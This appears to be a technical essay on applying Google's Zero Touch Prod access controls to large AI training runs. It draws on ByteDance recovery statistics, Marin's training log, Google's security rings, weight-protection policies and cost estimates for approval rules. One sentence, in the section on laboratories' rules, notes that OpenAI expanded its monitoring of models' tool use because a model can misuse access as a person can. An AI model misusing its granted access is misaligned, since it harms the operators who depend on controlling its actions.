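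When a run fails and the machines pass their tests, ByteRobust first tries a plain restart. If training fails again, it restores the earlier version of the code, on the assumption that a recent change caused the failure. It does this immediately if the logs already indicate a programming error. Engineers can then examine the faulty code while training continues.

Wan and colleagues break down the resolved incidents for two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One job trained a conventional "dense" model, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text.

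| How the incident was resolved | Dense model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a faulty machine and restarting | 128 (73.1%) | 71 (56.8%) |
| Removing suspect machines after comparing stack traces | 15 (8.6%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Restoring earlier code | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |
| Hot update for a deliberate change | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |

Engineers changed the dense model's run about once every four or five days and the mixture-of-experts model's run about once a day. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts models need more custom engineering. These changes and their reversals account for 18% of the resolved incidents in the dense run and 36% in the mixture-of-experts run. The breakdown omits any incidents that the system couldn't resolve, so it doesn't show how often engineers had to take over.

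Automation now installs and undoes changes, while people still decide what to change. The term "manual restart" can be misleading, since an engineer who requests a hot update doesn't have to log in to thousands of machines and restart them.

Meta also changed the training data during the Llama 3 run. It increased the proportion of non-English text and mathematics, added recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider poor. The 47 planned interruptions in the 54-day record include both automated maintenance and operators' changes to settings or data, so the number of stops for deliberate changes is unknown but no higher than 47. Engineers could also switch on more detailed monitoring without stopping the job.

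### Changes recorded in open training logs

Company papers mostly give the number of changes people made to a run, while the public log of Marin, an open AI research project, includes the reasons for them. In its 2025 run, Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 192,000 steps, and the team planned from the start to make changes during training.

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 and 21,010 | Moved to different hardware and adjusted the batch size | Training continued |
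| 56,400 | Lowered the limit on gradients from 1.0 to 0.2 | Sudden rises in the loss continued |
| 72,200 | Limited unusually large updates to the model | The rises continued, perhaps less severely |
| 80,000 | Tried another optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates | Training became unstable again |
| 80,000 | Returned to the checkpoint and changed the model's architecture | The rises stopped |
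| 160,000 | Repeated the final phase with corrected data | Most test scores improved |
| 174,000 | Added more programming data | Became part of the final model |

Hardware caused the team little trouble. The run began on machines that Google could take back whenever it needed them, but recovery from interruptions was "nearly automatic", according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The unstable training loss required weeks of human judgment, partly because outside experts disagreed about whether it mattered.

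The architecture change added a step called QK-Norm, which keeps some of the model's internal values from growing too large. Few production changes are as drastic, yet the model recovered within about ten billion tokens (short pieces of text), out of 6.4 trillion in the whole run. In an informal account, Marin concluded that "you can totally just change something major mid-run and it'll be okay". The failed optimizer change at the same checkpoint is a reason to be less confident. The team could risk both experiments because it could discard a bad result and go back to step 80,000.

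The log also records human mistakes. The team accidentally switched off its limit on large updates from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, which may have contributed to the worst instability. Later, it found that questions from a mathematics test had got into the training data. Someone had already corrected the program that prepared the data, but the cluster still held an older copy. Facebook's 2014 outage similarly came from a bug whose fix had not yet been deployed. The team also found that its method of shuffling the data was poor. It discarded and repeated 32,000 steps, equal to about a sixth of the training in the final model.

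Other open projects describe similar interventions in less detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recounts how the company restarted a small model's training run after a trillion tokens. The playbook also warns that published research tends to show only what worked, which makes successful runs look more orderly than they were.

People may have to intervene in a training run even if its loss never spikes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that Trinity Large, Arcee's 400-billion-parameter model, completed training on 17 trillion tokens with "zero loss spikes". The abstract of a talk published by AI Council, a conference organizer, mentions "six changes we shipped at once" when the model's method of choosing between its parts began to fail during training. Making all six together may have been the quickest way to save the run, but it would also have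 made it hard to tell which had worked.

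## Whether production services are a fair model for training runs

Training runs use the same kinds of machines, networks and storage as production services, but they don't behave like services. Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* compares training to building a program, with the training code and data as the source code and the model as the finished program. An ordinary build follows a fixed script, finishes quickly and takes little compute, whereas a large training run lasts for months while engineers keep changing the code and data.

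### Features the rule depends on

Zero Touch Prod depends on several features that services usually have and that training runs have only in part.

| Feature | Production service | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated operations | Engineers release, drain and restart in the same way many times | Recovery from hardware faults repeats, but many changes to the model or data happen only once |
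| Copies on which to try a change | The Shakespeare service has 37 independent copies | All the machines combine their results at every step |
| Easy rollback | Software reinstalls the previous version | Engineers load a checkpoint and repeat the lost work |
| Reviewed code | A colleague can review each release | A colleague can review the code, but not all the data |
| Known failure modes | Errors and slow responses set off alarms | Hangs and wrong results may give no clear sign |

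Training runs are most like production services in how they handle hardware faults. Software replaces failed machines hundreds of times in a large run and people rarely need to help, so this part of training already fits the rule.

Review fits training runs less well. Google points out that a dataset can change through cleaning or copying without getting a new version number, and may be too large for anyone to check after each change. Training often consists of improvised steps on several systems, with no central record. Because training is expensive, many tools also let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running job, so a check when the job starts could miss data added a week later.

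Google has begun to sign its models with the identity of the account that trained them, so that an insider can't replace a model unnoticed. It is also looking for ways to use its access logs to identify the data that went into each model. These records would help explain a bad model afterwards, but they wouldn't stop an engineer from making a bad change during the run.

### Why a few machines can't go first

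Amazon can try a new version on one machine because only the requests sent to that machine are at risk. In a training run, every machine affects all the others at every step. Suppose that N machines each hold a copy of the model and average their gradients, and that an engineer installs new code on k of them. The average gradient is then

g = (1 − k/N) × g_old + (k/N) × g_new

where g_old and g_new are the averages from the machines with the old and new code. Every machine applies the same g, so all the copies of the model remain identical. The engineer can compare the two groups' calculations within a step, but there aren't two models to compare afterwards.

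If the first stage of a rollout puts the new code on 1% of the machines, a slight error has only a hundredth of its full effect and is easy to miss. A severe error still spreads to every machine, because one invalid number makes the whole average invalid.

Most large runs also split the model itself across machines, which must exchange data in the same order and format. If the machines run versions of the code that use different formats, the job will probably crash or hang. Meta's method of dividing a run into groups lets the other groups continue when one fails, but it doesn't solve this problem because the groups still combine their gradients.

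Engineers can update software that doesn't affect the calculation, such as a temperature monitor, a few machines at a time. For training code, they can start a small separate job from a recent checkpoint and compare the results. But a small job may not reveal problems that appear only at larger scale. *From Detection to Recovery* analyzes a run in which training speed fell by 22% when the job grew from 16 machines to 60, and engineers had to tune the job repeatedly to recover the loss. Testing at full size would require a second cluster or pausing the main run.

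### A checkpoint as a form of rollback

A training run that uses 10,000 GPUs for 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $20,000 an hour, or $43.2 million in total.

To undo a bad change to a training run, engineers restore the earlier code and load a checkpoint from before the change. In one respect this is better than rolling back a service, because the checkpoint also removes the change's effects on the model, whereas restoring a service's old code doesn't recover failed requests or deleted data.

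Returning to the checkpoint discards all the training since then. Engineers lose $5,000 of work if they notice the fault after 15 minutes, but $7.2 million if the damage builds up unnoticed for 15 days, as it did in one of Microsoft's runs.

Saving checkpoints more often helps only when the fault is obvious. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. It stores backup copies on machines in other groups, so that removing a whole group of suspect machines doesn't destroy the only copy. But if a fault goes unnoticed and all the recent checkpoints are damaged, engineers need an older one, so they have to keep some for weeks.

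Each checkpoint is also a target for theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for long runs and "a portable copy of the model". It concludes that existing standards don't adequately cover access to them. The previous version of a web service is rarely as valuable, so companies can store it with less protection.

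### Google's four rings and three pools

Google sorts its programs into four classes, or rings, to decide which need strict controls, and assigns them to three pools of machines. It defines the rings as follows.

| Ring | Programs | Where they may run |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services critical to Google's security, such as identity management | Foundational machines only |
| Sensitive | Programs that could cause widespread outages or that can read sensitive data, such as customers' data | Production machines only |
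| Hardened | Less critical programs that use Binary Authorization for Borg or run in a sandbox | Production machines by preference, or development machines |
| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines only |

Hardened programs may use spare capacity in two pools, but they can't start new jobs. An attacker who hijacks one on a development machine therefore can't use it to launch a program on a production machine.

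*Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) explains that engineers may suspend the rules during a sudden overload to prevent an outage, although this makes it easier for an attack to spread. The article describes a simpler version with three rings and two pools.

The unhardened ring exists partly because of work like machine learning. Czapiński and Wolafka write that binary authorization "greatly reduces velocity" in early development and experiments, such as fine-tuning a model. Google wrote more mildly in 2024 that the check "might reduce velocity" for new systems and for experiments without sensitive data, such as work on data that is already public. It still concluded that some programs must always run without the check.

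Google acknowledges in its description of Binary Authorization for Borg that human review before deployment doesn't suit the repeated small changes of machine-learning development. It uses "alternative controls" instead but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't judge whether they are as strong as human review.

### An experiment with valuable weights

A training run can be an experiment and also contain a model worth tens of millions of dollars, so it has no obvious place in Google's rings. Its code changes often, which suggests putting it in the unhardened ring with the development machines. But those machines may run untrusted code, and their permissions are looser to make debugging easier. The model's weights (its learned parameters) are valuable enough to suggest the sensitive ring, which requires binary authorization, though Google's definition of that ring mentions only user and customer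 data.

A program can qualify for the hardened ring without any review by running in a sandbox. But the ring has limited value as a compromise for training runs, because Google designed it mainly to protect other programs from the job, not the job itself. Czapiński and Wolafka consider a sandbox insufficient for sensitive programs, because Google needs to know that these programs work correctly as well as that they don't interfere with others. Training is also hard to sandbox because it relies on specialized hardware.

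The appropriate ring may change during the run. The weights start as random numbers that nobody would steal, but halfway through the imagined run they have cost $21.6 million to produce. If the finished model will be sensitive, it is safer to treat the run as sensitive from the start. A company could instead start the job on development machines and use a checkpoint to move it to production machines later, but someone might have tampered with the code or data by then.

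### Laboratories' rules on access

AI companies have published more about keeping weights from leaving their systems than about what staff may do to a live training run. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than governments. The controls include two-person approval for access to weights, stricter procedures for making changes, and lists of approved programs for devices such as employees' computers.

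Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, and copying it out at ten megabits a second would take about 18 days. The limit works even if nobody has reviewed the program that sends the data, so it suits research well, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from ruining the model by mistake.

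Anthropic expected that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". It has since revised the policy behind these measures and published a version 3.1, so the details may have changed.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused a major training run while it tightened security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many jobs would stay paused until OpenAI moved them to upgraded environments. The strictest controls applied to its Astra models, which might have been capable of very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' tool use, since a model can misuse access just as a person can.

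Because such a pause is expensive, it may be cheaper to build in controls from the start. If the imagined run stopped for a week and its GPUs had no other work, the company would lose $3.36 million, as much as it would lose from 672 halts of 15 minutes each.

Fortune (2026) reported that one AI company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing" at AI companies.

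In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) found a lack of established standards specifically for AI data centers. They recommend human approval for critical actions, but their example is releasing a model, not changing a live run. Their reference design is based on supercomputers and keeps the interactive shells available to users, the kind of access that Google spent years removing.

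A much stricter proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would keep the most capable models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Every program in an enclave must first pass tests and carry a signature, and nobody may write code there interactively. Privileged operations on the weights need two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

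People and AI models could run unreviewed experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, on a network with no external connections. Google's rings don't accommodate experimental training or fine-tuning of a protected model. Under this design, that work belongs in an enclave because it requires direct use of the model's weights.

The proposal is a preliminary draft, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that some of it differs significantly from current practice. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted it. We also can't tell from these announcements and drafts how many people can log in to a training cluster or how often they do.

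### Final runs and everyday research

The case for applying Zero Touch Prod to a large final run is mainly financial. One bad command can waste the work of every GPU, and engineers make few enough changes that a colleague can examine each one. Suppose each approval halts the imagined run for 15 minutes, which costs $5,000. Fifty approvals would cost $250,000, or about 0.6% of the run's total. The controls would recover that cost by preventing a single mistake that would have wasted 12.5 hours of the run.

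The percentage would be the same for a run on 100,000 GPUs, because the cost of each halt and the cost of the run both grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. It would double if engineers made twice as many changes. Both figures are probably too high, since approvers can usually review changes while training continues.

Review is less useful when nobody knows whether a change will help, because reviewers are better at catching implementation errors than bad ideas. The new optimizer that made Marin's run unstable could have passed a code review, since the code may have done exactly what its author intended.

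Everyday research has the opposite economics. If 200 researchers each started ten small experiments a day and a colleague spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 333 hours a day, the full-time work of about 42 people. An experiment that uses eight GPUs for two hours costs $32. A ten-minute review costs $25 at $150 an hour, so reviews would have to save almost four in five experiments from complete failure to pay for themselves.

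That argument depends on the experiments being cheap and isolated. An experiment on 1,000 GPUs for a week costs $336,000, so it deserves some review even if the company calls it research. Even a small experiment needs strict controls if it uses the final model's weights or has credentials that work on the main cluster. A company could set its rules according to what a job costs and what it can access. Researchers could work freely on small models, but their code would need review before it entered the final run.

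### A planned code change

Suppose an engineer has written a more efficient version of one calculation and expects it to make the imagined run 5% faster. A procedure that combined Google's controls with ByteDance's might work as follows:

1. A colleague reviews the code, and the build system signs the new version.
2. A small job loads a recent checkpoint and runs a few steps with the old code and the new. The results should match.
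3. The engineer asks a safe proxy to install the change. The proxy checks that the request names the right run, that the old version is still available and that no other change is in progress. A second person approves.
4. Software installs the new version at the next hardware failure, or stops the job to install it.
5. Software monitors the run. ByteDance's system treats a fivefold rise in the loss or in the size of the gradients as a sign of a fault. If that happens, engineers can restore the old code and the last good checkpoint.

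The GPUs are idle only during the fourth step. Wan and colleagues found that restarts to change code or data in two large ByteDance jobs took 57 seconds on average. A restart of that length would cost about $320 on the imagined run.

Waiting for approval also delays the benefit. A 5% gain in speed is worth about $950 an hour, so a five-hour wait would cost slightly less than one 15-minute halt. There is little financial reason to skip the review, even if the reviewer is asleep when the engineer finishes the code.

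A change to the data is harder to check because new data should change the results, so the second step can't require a match. A fivefold rise in the loss would reveal a disaster, but not a mixture of data that makes the finished model slightly worse at mathematics. Engineers may need days of further training and testing to discover the smaller problem. If they do, they can go back to a checkpoint saved before the change.

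### An unexplained hang

Suppose the same run stops at 3 a.m. without an error message. ByteDance's system investigates once network traffic between GPUs has been at zero for ten minutes, a wait that would cost $3,300 here. It compares what the machines were doing, removes a suspect group of them, and restarts the job. If that fails, it can test the hardware, restart again, go back to earlier code, and finally run a reduced version of the job on different groups of machines.

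Engineers designed these remedies in advance and software carries them out, so they fit Zero Touch Prod even when nobody knows what caused a failure. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, monitoring software resolved 32.5% of failures by identifying machines to remove. Reverting to earlier code resolved another 9.2%, and only 1.2% required the search with reduced jobs.

If the job hangs again after all this, a person has to investigate. The cause could be in almost any part of the system. ByteDance traced 26 hangs in one month among jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 21 to infrastructure and five to engineers' code. A fault in the software that manages the network switches can look the same as a mistake in the checkpoint settings, so it may not be clear at first which team should investigate or who is qualified to approve that team's commands.

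If the investigation takes 40 commands, the cost of waiting depends on what needs approval.

| Approval rule | Time spent waiting | Cost of idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes for every command | 80 minutes | $26,700 |
| Two minutes for each of the ten commands that could change something | 20 minutes | $6,700 |
| Two minutes for the whole session | 2 minutes | $670 |

Approving the whole session takes the least effort but gives the weakest check. Exempting read-only commands is a reasonable compromise for many services, but on a training machine reading can be dangerous. A list of the functions a program was running reveals little, but a copy of a GPU's memory may contain part of the model.

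Diagnostic tools can also have unexpected effects. One at ByteDance accidentally removed a setting that fixed the GPUs' speed, which slowed training. A policy that exempted all diagnostics from approval would have let that happen.

The proposed weight enclaves would make such an investigation even slower. An engineer who needed a new diagnostic script would have to get it tested and signed before running it. If this took an hour, the idle GPUs would cost $20,000, and the script might only show that the engineer needed a different one.

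Engineers also have to weigh restarting the run against finding out what happened, since every minute the job stays frozen costs $333 but a restart erases much of the evidence. They can set the suspect machines aside and continue with spares. Keeping six eight-GPU machines out of use costs only $96 an hour in total, so engineers can afford to study them for days.

They could then use a shell without endangering the run, but would first need to remove any weights and credentials, which might destroy more evidence. The fault might also never recur outside the full job. AWS accepts a similar limitation with Nitro, where engineers must sometimes try to reproduce a fault on separate hardware.

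Better monitoring would reduce the number of investigations but is unlikely to eliminate them. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that Lablup's engineers searched 751 measurements for early signs of ten GPU failures and found no single measurement that gave a consistent warning across the different types of failure. Operators of the same cluster had no measurements of each training step, so they had to compare the speeds of separate training sessions to discover that some machines were slow.

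Engineers can write checks for a planned change while the run continues, because they know what the correct result should look like. During an unexplained hang, they don't yet know what to check, and every approval keeps the GPUs idle longer. The closest precedent at Google is a small group of infrastructure teams that still use shells with a colleague's approval. A training team could allow the same access for a limited time and on as few machines as possible, then turn the commands that found the fault into a tool for similar hangs.
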